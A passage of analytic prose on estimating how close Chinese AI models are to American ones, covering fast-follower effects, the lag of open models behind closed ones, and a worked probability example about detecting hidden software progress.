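An analyst should therefore raise the estimate of how close Chinese models are. A good Chinese model is also weaker evidence of a crash program, since a fast follower doesn't need one. An American sprint would gain the United States less, because if abilities reach open models four to seven months after they appear in closed ones, the sprint will speed up the Chinese as well.

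The possibility of hidden progress in software raises the estimate. Separating enough uranium for a bomb took large plants, but a few people might find a better way to train a model and store it in a short file. They would still need a lot of computing to use it at scale, but perhaps no more than their company already had. Suppose each search had only a 10 percent chance of finding such a program if it existed, instead of 40 percent. Three independent searches that found nothing would then lower a 50 percent estimate only to 42 percent.
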